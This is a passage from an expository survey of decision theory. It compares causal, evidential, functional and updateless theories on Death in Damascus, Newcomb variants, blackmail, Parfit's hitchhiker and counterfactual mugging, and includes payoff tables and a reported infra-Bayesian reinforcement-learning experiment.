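Neither act causally dominates the other. CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she is equally sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, staying looks better. Joyce's method of deliberating until the acts look equally good brings her to a credence of 0.5005 that she will stay. Each act is then worth $499.50, and either is permissible.

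She knows throughout that she will die whichever she does. To apply FDT, she considers each possible output of her function. If it outputs "stay", Death goes to Damascus and she gets nothing. If it outputs "flee", Death goes to Aleppo and she loses $1. She should therefore stay, which is also EDT's answer.

In a variant due to Ahmed, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. If she lets the coin choose her city, Death can predict the purchase but not how the coin lands, so she has a 50% chance of survival, worth $499 after the price. Without the coin, she will certainly die. CDT still recommends keeping the dollar because, as with the Frustrater's boxes, it always values at least one city at $500 or more. FDT and EDT both recommend buying the coin.

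### A causally dominated climb

CDT's defenders have proposed several ways to handle unstable cases, so Levinstein and Soares constructed a case that does not depend on how CDT treats instability. In Death on Olympus, the agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she goes somewhere Death did not predict, she becomes immortal, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

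| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities causally dominate Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But the agent will meet Death wherever she goes, and she gets nothing in a city but comes out $500 ahead on Olympus. FDT and EDT both recommend climbing, but Levinstein and Soares argue that only FDT does so for the right reason, since EDT would give the same weight to a correlation that did not depend on the agent's decision.

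A defender of causal dominance can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that a friend who had read Death's appointment book would always tell the agent not to climb. Still, this case is harder for causal theorists than Newcomb's, because they have no stable alternative to offer. Whichever city she settles on, Aleppo or Damascus, the other looks better. By Spencer and Wells's standard, actual value cannot guide her, because she has no stable access to the fact that any one act has the highest actual value. Someone who accepts their argument for taking two boxes can therefore also accept the climb. Death on Olympus is good evidence against causal dominance as a universal rule, but much weaker evidence for taking one box.

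### Predictors that do not model the agent

FDT sometimes recommends two-boxing against an accurate predictor. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will take both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on the output of her decision function.

The same holds for the predictor that is right about everyone because it checks their ages. An older FDT agent can be certain that the forecast matches her act and still take both boxes. A younger one who took both would get $1,001,000 and prove the predictor wrong, so she cannot both foresee doing what FDT recommends and remain certain that the forecast matches her act. Certainty that the forecast is right is not enough to establish the FDT argument for taking one box.

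The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers this a serious weakness. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision procedure, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the intuition for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in such cases. Their view would then be close to that of Neal, who recommends one-boxing only when the predictor simulates the agent, but they could no longer claim support from everyone who finds one-boxing obvious.

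MacAskill also objects that FDT requires a sharp line where none exists. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, both makes people take one box and causes the million to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor, at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation to taking one box.

There may not be a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The calculator computes a different function from ours if the sign means the same thing in that country, but the same function in another notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. FDT's advice should not depend on how someone chooses to read the symbols. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory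 of when two algorithms are similar, but do not supply one.

### Whether FDT evaluates the right thing

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. According to Schwarz, someone choosing between two acts should consider what would happen if she performed each one. FDT instead has her consider what would happen if FDT recommended each one, which is a hypothesis about every agent who has ever used the theory.

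The two questions have different answers in a case of blackmail. An agent can pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining her. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable predictor and rarely threatens people who would refuse. FDT advises her to refuse, because if it recommended refusal, she would probably never have been threatened. Schwarz objects that once the threat has arrived, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this kind of advice, since they think an agent should ask how the whole universe would look if her decision function behaved differently. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

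A second case, Procreation, is more damaging to FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT implied that one should not have children in this situation, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. A brother who followed CDT would also exist, and would live happily without children.

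A defender of FDT might call this problem unfair because the son's existence depends on his father's act as well as his own. But the million in Newcomb's problem also depends on someone else's act, the predictor's. If that is fair because the predictor's act depends on the agent's function, it is hard to see why the father's act would make this problem unfair.

Schwarz adds that agents can escape blackmail without a new theory of choice. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. But changing what agents care about does not help in Newcomb's problem, where the agent cares only about money.

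### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff.

In MacAskill's example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note saying it expected her to choose the right box. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

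CDT and EDT advise her to pay $100 and live. FDT advises her to take the left box, assuming that the simulation saw the same bomb and note. Let *D* be the loss, in dollars, that she would suffer by burning to death. Then

expected loss if F outputs "left" = *D*/10²⁴

expected loss if F outputs "right" = 100.

Under FDT, the left box is the better choice as long as *D* is below 10²⁶ dollars. The calculation gives no special weight to the bomb in front of her, because FDT has her suppose that she might have seen something else if her function had a different output.

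Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. If agents who would take the left box go through this procedure a trillion trillion times, about one meets a bomb and the rest save $100. Taking the left box is therefore optimal under the problem's own probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that the answer depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, so a real bomb would mean the predictor had erred, and even an agent who reasons as Demski does would take the right box.

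Demski's reply explains why someone might want to be disposed to take the left box before the predictor studies her. It does not answer MacAskill's principle, which concerns an agent who already knows that she is the exception.

A perfect predictor puts a bomb in the left box only for people who will take the right one, so an agent who would take the left box never finds a bomb there, and no one ever burns. Anyone who reads the note and trusts the predictor completely must conclude that she will take the right box and pay $100. Proponents and critics of FDT would still disagree about what to do on seeing the bomb, but no one who follows FDT would ever see it.

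FDT can conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs even when the predictor is perfect. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, an FDT agent would see the million and the thousand and still take only the million. The principle does not apply to the ordinary problem, because the agent cannot see whether the million is there.

### Supposing a false output

FDT's hardest technical problem is that its central supposition can be logically impossible. A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the agent's function outputs "one box", that is a logical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. To evaluate two-boxing, she must suppose that the function outputs "both boxes", which no consistent description of the world allows. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and those about logic or mathematics are often called logical counterfactuals.

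Schwarz explains why FDT cannot use the kind of supposition found in mathematical proofs. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT reasoned this way, the supposition that the function outputs "both boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million.

An agent who supposes a false output presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms entail a different output, so her revised credences would break the laws of probability, since she would be certain of the axioms while rejecting one of their consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preference, applies to FDT too. Schwarz doubts this, partly because the theorem requires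 coherent probabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their calculations by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her function's output. Changing a variable in a graph is easy to define, even if the change is impossible. But then the graph contains the answer that a theory of counterpossibles was supposed to provide. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for finding such a graph from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

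They also considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. This would not help, because the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses. She would still have to suppose that this function behaved differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory partly by comparing its reasoning to that of mathematicians, who reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true. People therefore evidently have workable ways of thinking about things that may turn out to be impossible. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because an FDT agent must be able to suppose that she takes both boxes even after she has worked out that her function outputs "one box".

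The second comparison is with CDT in a deterministic world, where the agent can perform only one act but still has to imagine performing others. This difficulty is similar to FDT's, but the CDT agent can describe a consistent world in which it acts differently, perhaps one with a slightly different past, while no consistent world exists in which the same function has a different output.

### Uncertainty about one's own policy

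Schwarz wondered why FDT needs an impossible supposition when the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which could be false without being contradictory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of learning agents based on a related idea. Its agent does not know which policy it is running and treats its own acts as evidence about which one it is.

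The agent's hypotheses are whole "universes", each of which is a program that produces both the agent's acts and everything it observes. Let *w*(λ | *h*) be its credence in universe λ after a history *h*, and λ(A | *h*) the probability of act A in that universe. When the agent considers A, it revises its credences by the ordinary rule for evidence:

*w*(λ | *h*, A) = *w*(λ | *h*) × λ(A | *h*) / Σ *w*(λ′ | *h*) × λ′(A | *h*).

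Weight shifts toward universes in which the agent would probably do A. Every universe on the list is possible, so the agent never has to suppose that a function returns something other than its actual output.

The link between the agent and a predictor comes from the initial credences, which give more weight to universes with short programs. A program that contains one decision procedure and uses it twice, once for the agent and once for the predictor's model, is shorter than one with two unrelated procedures. Suppose each universe in which the forecast matches the act has a program ten bits shorter than each universe in which it doesn't. Each bit doubles the weight, so a matching universe starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of a mismatched one. The probability of the million, conditional on one-boxing, is 1,024/1,025. One-boxing is worth about $999,024 and two-boxing about $1,976.

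Meulemans and colleagues say that their framework captures some of the core intuitions of FDT without using logical counterfactuals. The framework has large practical limits. Its ideal agents are incomputable, so no computer program could implement them exactly. The proof that they can predict one another consistently assumes that they all consult the same idealised source of answers, called an oracle. Like any evidential reasoner, each agent must also remain somewhat uncertain about its own actions.

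The framework is also a form of EDT, as its inventors state, so it faces objections that Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to avoid. One is the cosmic ray problem. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is nearly certain that she takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray. EDT therefore values taking the $100 at about −$900 and recommends the $1, which confirms her expectation.

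Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents can fall into traps of the same kind. For any deterministic policy in any environment, some initial beliefs make that policy the agent's best response, because the agent takes any departure from the policy as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It therefore never departs and never finds out that it was wrong. XOR blackmail is also a problem. After reading the letter, an agent who conditions on her own acts has excellent evidence that paying correlates with a termite-free house, and the rule for evidence gives her no reason to ignore it.

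## Updateless decision theory and choosing by policy

An evidential agent who reads the letter about termites will pay $1,000, although she would have planned to refuse if she had thought about such letters in advance. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows that plan. She scores whole policies using the probabilities she held before any letter came, picks the best one, and does what it prescribes for her situation. The idea that a rational agent acts as she would have planned is older than UDT, and philosophers first worked it out for promises and threats.

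### Reasons to keep a plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help her only if he expects help in return, and he can tell a sincere assurance from a false one. But the farmer is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once her own crops are in, she would only lose by helping him. If she always does what is best for her from the moment of choice onward, she cannot sincerely promise to help, so each of them harvests alone.

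Gauthier concludes that an agent should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on her life, including the options it opens up. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads her to return help can assure others that she will, and she comes out ahead even after repaying their help.

Gauthier once held that it is rational to carry out a plan if it was rational to make and circumstances turn out as the agent foresaw. He gives this up in *Assure and Threaten*. Suppose that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 8 units of value if she is lucky, which has probability 0.8, and with nothing if she is not. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to her. Assuring the neighbour that she will return his help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so she should do it. But if she is unlucky, honouring the assurance leaves her worse off than if she had never given it, and Gauthier's later rule releases her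 from any such commitment. The neighbour can foresee this. An assurance that lapses if she is unlucky is worth 8 to him and harvesting alone is worth 9, so he doesn't help, and she gets 5 instead of 6.4. As a partial remedy, Gauthier allows her to honour a losing assurance if it belongs to a general policy that has left her better off overall.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen's "resolute" chooser settles on the best plan and later carries it out. A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. Greene points out that resolute choice helps only an agent who has had the chance to commit to a plan. Someone who first hears of Newcomb's boxes after the prediction has no plan to keep to, so she takes both boxes.

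Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, removes this limit. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" has an agent do what she would have wanted to bind herself to, whether or not she ever had the opportunity. Let *f* be a policy that covers every decision problem she might face. Its score is

CoEU(*f*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *f*) × *iu*(*w*),

where *w* ranges over possible worlds and *ic* and *iu* are her initial credences and utilities. The colon can stand for either causal or evidential supposition, so the theory comes in both versions. Neither requires willpower or foresight.

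Meacham argues against a defence of ordinary decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, so she takes them all under both CDT and EDT, for a total of −9. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself to a plan, not the theories. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and that her success in that problem does not excuse the theories' bad advice to Eve. Cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop after, say, a hundred pieces, even if she cannot bind herself.

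### The algorithm and its revision

In 2009 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong. It asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with source code S, which takes an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The physical world is a program, or one of several candidate programs, that runs S. If S returns Y instead of Z on input X, every program that calls S, or something logically equivalent to S, with X will run differently. The algorithm should return the output that makes these programs run best.

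McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the formulas. Let E be one way in which all the candidate programs might run, and U(E) its utility. A "mathematical intuition" M gives the probability that they would run in that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The first version of the theory, UDT1, returns the output with the highest value of

EU(Y on input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

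An ordinary agent would first discard the worlds that X rules out, but UDT1 keeps them in the sum. Such a world can still affect the choice if what happens in it depends on the output for X. Otherwise it adds the same amount to every option and makes no difference.

A flaw in UDT1 is that it optimises the output for one input at a time, so it has to guess what it would do on the others. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same sum had the coin landed the other way. It should ask for $20. But suppose it has credence *k* that it would ask for $10 on tails, and treats that answer as independent of its answer on heads. After heads, asking for $10 is worth 10*k* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *k*), so it asks for $10 whenever *k* is above 2/3. If it has the same credence about heads when it sees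 tails, it asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, as it expected. A UDT1 agent with a better mathematical intuition would ask for $20, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the agent has one.

Dai's revision of 2010, UDT1.1, chooses all the outputs together:

1. List every policy *f*, that is, every way of assigning an output to each possible input.
2. Score each policy by EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), where M now gives the probability that the programs would run in way E if the algorithm followed *f*.
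3. Pick the policy with the highest score, *f*\*.
4. On receiving input X, return *f*\*(X).

The coin example has four policies. Asking for $20 both times scores 20, asking for $10 both times scores 10, and the two mixed policies score 0.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls this "policy selection", but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses "updatelessness" instead, because choosing between policies does not change an agent's answers if she first conditions on what she has seen. The 2023 paper also describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality.

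### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

If the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the two boxes, as they do when a friend tells her what the opaque box holds. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so followers of either theory get only $1,000.

Under UDT, the agent considers four policies. Meacham adds two stipulations to make each one well defined. An agent may not play if her policy makes a correct forecast impossible, and the predictor leaves the box empty if either forecast would be correct.

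| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | What the predictor does | Her winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one** | Take one | Fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| **Take both** | Take both | Leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| **Take one** | Take both | Could do either, so leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| **Take both** | Take one | Cannot forecast correctly | Not allowed to play |

UDT picks the first policy, so an agent who sees the million takes it and leaves the thousand. The policy also tells her to walk away with nothing if the box is empty. With a perfect predictor she never has to do so, but if she would take the thousand in that situation, the stingy predictor would leave the box empty. (A predictor that looked only at what she would do on seeing the million would fill the box for the third policy as well.)

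According to Greene, Arntzenius calls people who take only one transparent box "insane". Those people leave with a thousand times as much money as he would by taking both.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert. In one version, a driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 from her bank account when they arrive. He reads faces perfectly and will leave her to die if he foresees that she won't pay. Once she is in town, paying can no longer affect whether he rescues her.

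If survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, the policy of paying is worth $999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. She therefore pays if she follows UDT. If she follows CDT or EDT, she would keep the money once she was safe, so the driver leaves her in the desert.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls this case isomorphic to the transparent Newcomb problem. The similarity is clear if we add $1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's payoffs, so that she has $1,000,000 if the driver rescues her and she pays, $1,001,000 if he rescues her and she doesn't, and $1,000 if he drives on. The match is not quite exact, because someone who sees an empty box still has a choice to make, while a hitchhiker left in the desert has none.

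Gauthier's later rule also requires the hitchhiker to pay, because she is better off than if she had never been willing to pay. She is like the farmer whose neighbour has already helped her.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov proposed a case in 2009 in which the agent gets nothing in return for keeping to the best policy. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if it foresees that she would have paid on tails. She learns that the coin landed tails.

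| Policy | Heads | Tails | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay on tails** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Refuse on tails** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under UDT, she hands over the money. The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability *r*, paying scores 5,000*r* − 50 and refusing scores 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is the better policy whenever *r* exceeds 0.505.

Under CDT and EDT, she should refuse to pay unless she thinks she may be the predictor's simulation. Gauthier's later rule also allows her to refuse, since she would be $100 richer if she had never been disposed to pay. It could require her to pay only if paying were part of a wider policy that had already gained her more than it lost her.

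*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that needs no unusual predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses more money the higher his figure is, say the square of that probability in dollars. When her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. UDT therefore has her hide a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents. People follow a similar policy when they decline to answer harmless questions so that their silence on other occasions reveals nothing.

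### Consistency and its price

UDT is dynamically consistent by construction. An agent uses no observations in the first three steps of the algorithm, so she gets the same ranking of policies whenever she carries out those steps. As McAllister notes, if she remembers *f*\*, she never has to calculate expected utility again. As long as her prior and values stay fixed, nothing she observes can make her prefer a different policy. Meacham claims a form of self-endorsement for cohesive decision theory too, since it always selects the act an agent would have bound herself to and so gives her no reason to adopt another theory in cases such as transparent Newcomb.

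In return, she must sometimes perform an act that she knows to be worse at the time:

| Case | What she knows | What UDT requires | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparent Newcomb** | The million is in the box | Leave the visible thousand | $1,000 |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker** | She is safe in town | Pay the driver | $1,000 |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | The coin landed tails | Pay the predictor | $100 |

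MacAskill's bomb is a more extreme example of the same cost. All these acts violate MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

The argument from riches supports UDT less in the mugging than in the other two cases. With perfect predictors, everyone who follows UDT in the transparent Newcomb problem or in the desert ends up better off than everyone who does not. In the mugging, those who pay do better on average, but among people whose coin landed tails, all those who refuse end up richer than those who pay. A defender of UDT has to say that the average over both results is the right measure even for someone who knows how the coin landed. A further question is whether a bad act can be part of the best policy, with acts and policies judged by different standards.

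A further, practical objection is that UDT scores a policy on the assumption that the agent will follow it, however unlikely that is. Meacham describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she did not drink, but who expects to give in to temptation if she goes. Ordinary decision theory recommends that she stay at home, but cohesive decision theory recommends that she go, because going and staying sober is the best policy. Meacham accepts this as a counterintuitive result.

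### Dominance between policies

A two-boxer may try to apply dominance to policies. Whatever is in the opaque box, an agent who always takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than one who always takes only the opaque box. So the policy of taking both seems to dominate.

This argument doesn't meet the independence condition. The options here are policies, and the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on the policy it foresees. The contents of the box therefore depend on the agent's policy, just as the condition of the moviegoer's windshield depends on whether she pays.

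The coin in counterfactual mugging is independent of the policy, so the agent can compare policies state by state. Paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails, so neither policy dominates. More generally, UDT never selects a policy if another dominates it across states whose probabilities are the same under both, for the same reason that CDT never selects a causally dominated act.

McClennen used dominance between plans to argue against sophisticated choice. According to *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay somebody a modest fee to carry out her plan, although she would do better, whatever happens, by carrying it out herself. Suppose the hitchhiker could hire a lawyer for $50 to ensure that the driver gets his money. A sophisticated chooser who foresees that she would otherwise refuse to pay will hire the lawyer and end up with $998,950.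 A resolute chooser pays the driver without hiring the lawyer and keeps $999,000. The evidentialist in Wells's example makes a similar mistake when she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. Under UDT she would look at the light and take the box free in either case.

Greene mentions another principle related to dominance, from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. Under this principle, an agent should choose an option now if she can tell that she would regard it as best whatever full information revealed. CDT satisfies the principle by recommending both boxes whether or not they are transparent, and UDT does so by recommending one box in both cases. EDT violates it. The principle links the choice with opaque boxes to the choice with transparent ones, but it doesn't favor taking one box or both.

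The reply to the two-boxer assumes that the forecast depends on the policy in a sense that matters to choice. On the evidential version of the theory it does, because following a policy is evidence of what the predictor foresaw. The causal version has more difficulty. Greene points out that an agent who consults credences from before she had any evidence must ask whether the forecast has already happened. Let *e* be her initial credence that it is still to come. With a near-perfect predictor,

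CoEU(one-boxing) − CoEU(two-boxing) ≈ 1,000,000*e* − 1,000,

so if *e* is below 0.001, the causal version recommends two boxes. Meacham gives the extreme case of a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. Not even a binding commitment would then have any causal influence on it.

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a policy-based form of CDT to deal with this. It treats predictors and simulations as responding to the agent's policy, so an agent who chooses between policies can take their responses into account. Barnett then has to explain what a policy is and when it exists. Dai avoids the question of timing by using logical rather than causal consequences, but this brings back the difficulty of supposing that a function returns an output it does not return. A two-boxer who rejects all these kinds of dependence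 can still apply dominance to policies after the forecast. If the predictor only checks people's ages, the forecast does not depend on the policy either causally or logically, and dominance between policies does favour two-boxing.

### Which prior to use

Some critics ask why an agent who knows that the coin landed tails should act on probabilities from before the toss. Meacham answers that if they assume a reasonable act is one that maximises expected utility by current credences, they take for granted the theory in dispute. If they are asking for evidence for cohesive decision theory, the evidence is how well its advice fits our judgements about cases. This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it helps UDT little in counterfactual mugging, where many people judge that the agent should keep her $100.

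An agent who accepts the idea still needs to know which prior to use. Meacham considers three candidates. The first is the agent's actual first credences, but there seems to be nothing special about what she happened to believe as an infant. The second is her "ur-prior", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Meacham finds this more attractive than the first, but philosophers disagree about whether everyone has the same ur-prior. The third is the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

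The choice matters because no policy does best against every possible predictor. In Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon gives a million dollars to people it believes are disposed to take both boxes. Schwarz argues that this is no less fair than Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards the opposite disposition. Suppose both predictors are perfect and an agent's prior gives equal odds of meeting either. A policy of one-boxing wins $1,000,000 from Newcomb's predictor and nothing from the demon, while two-boxing wins $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor and $1,000,000 from the demon. Two-boxing has the higher score, so UDT recommends it even when the agent knows she is facing Newcomb's predictor. UDT recommends one-boxing only if the prior makes Newcomb's predictor somewhat more likely than the demon. *Achilles Heels* describes a harsher case, in which a powerful being destroys any agent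 it finds using a particular decision theory.

Uncertainty about mathematics makes the choice of prior harder. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before the agent calculates the digit, paying looks like the best policy. Once she finds that it is odd, she knows the reward was never possible. Under UDT, she pays if her prior predates the calculation and refuses if it already includes all mathematical truths. Dai assumed a subroutine for mathematical intuition as a placeholder and left logical uncertainty as an open problem.

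### Whether UDT ignores information

An updateless agent never revises the probabilities she uses to rank policies, but the policies can respond to everything she observes. In one of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. An AI predicts the colour of each ball as someone draws it, and for each ball it scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, so the AI says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent who updated her beliefs would say the same. The 252 possible orders of colours are equally likely, and this policy scores a total of −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, in each. Saying 1/2 every time scores −10.

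The agreement has a general explanation. Suppose that what happens after each observation *o* depends only on the act *f*(*o*) that the policy prescribes there. Then

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*o*) × V(*f*(*o*), *o*),

where V is the expected value of the act given that observation. The agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, which is what an agent who updates does. UDT departs from ordinary advice only if something in one branch depends on what she would do in another, as the reward on heads depends on her response to tails. Barnett also defends the refusal to condition on observations in such cases, as a virtue in an agent who needs to give reliable assurances.

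Updatelessness makes mistakes in the prior more harmful. An agent who updates can recover from a poor prior as evidence accumulates, but an updateless agent keeps using it to decide how much each branch matters. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealised Bayesian prior contains every possibility by definition, but no real agent has such a prior.

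### An agent without a single prior

One response is to stop relying on a single prior. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism lets an agent keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. The agent calculates each policy's expected value under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps that branch's expected value in its total. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying would therefore still be worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 after the coin landed tails, because the total would still include the $5,000 from the heads branch.

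In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chose a policy of taking one box with some probability *p*. A predictor of accuracy *α* read the policy and forecast one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's expected winnings were therefore

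10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*).

Raising *p* increases this sum when 10(2*α* − 1) is greater than 1, which means *α* is above 0.55. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold, since the small prize is a tenth of the large one.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

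On average over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below the threshold and one box above it, and its winnings matched the best possible. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

The Newcomb result is modest because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that maximised expected winnings over policies would have done the same. The experiment confirms that choosing by policy leads to one-boxing when the forecast depends on the policy, but it does not show that an agent ought to take that dependence into account when choosing. The "perfect" predictor in this set-up also differs from the usual one, because its individual forecasts can be wrong if the agent randomises. It forecasts one-boxing at the same rate as the agent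 one-boxes, but does not always match each choice.

Another of their experiments measured how much an agent loses by reasoning from the worst case. The agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a chance of losing 1,000 units. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that began with a fixed credence that the world was risky. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for someone who knew which world they were in.

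| Worlds that were in fact risky | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, credence 99% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, credence 1% | 609.6 |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| **1%** | Bayesian, credence 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the heavy losses of the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. But when nearly all the worlds were safe, it kept away from the better arm, and its median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

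## Perfect prediction between players of a game

Newcomb's predictor has no stake in what the agent chooses, but in a game every player has something to win, and all of them may be able to predict one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

Lewis describes a version with Newcomb's prizes. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who leaves the money gets nothing for doing so, but her partner then receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's winnings are as follows:

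| | The other leaves the thousand | The other takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the thousand** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take the thousand** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

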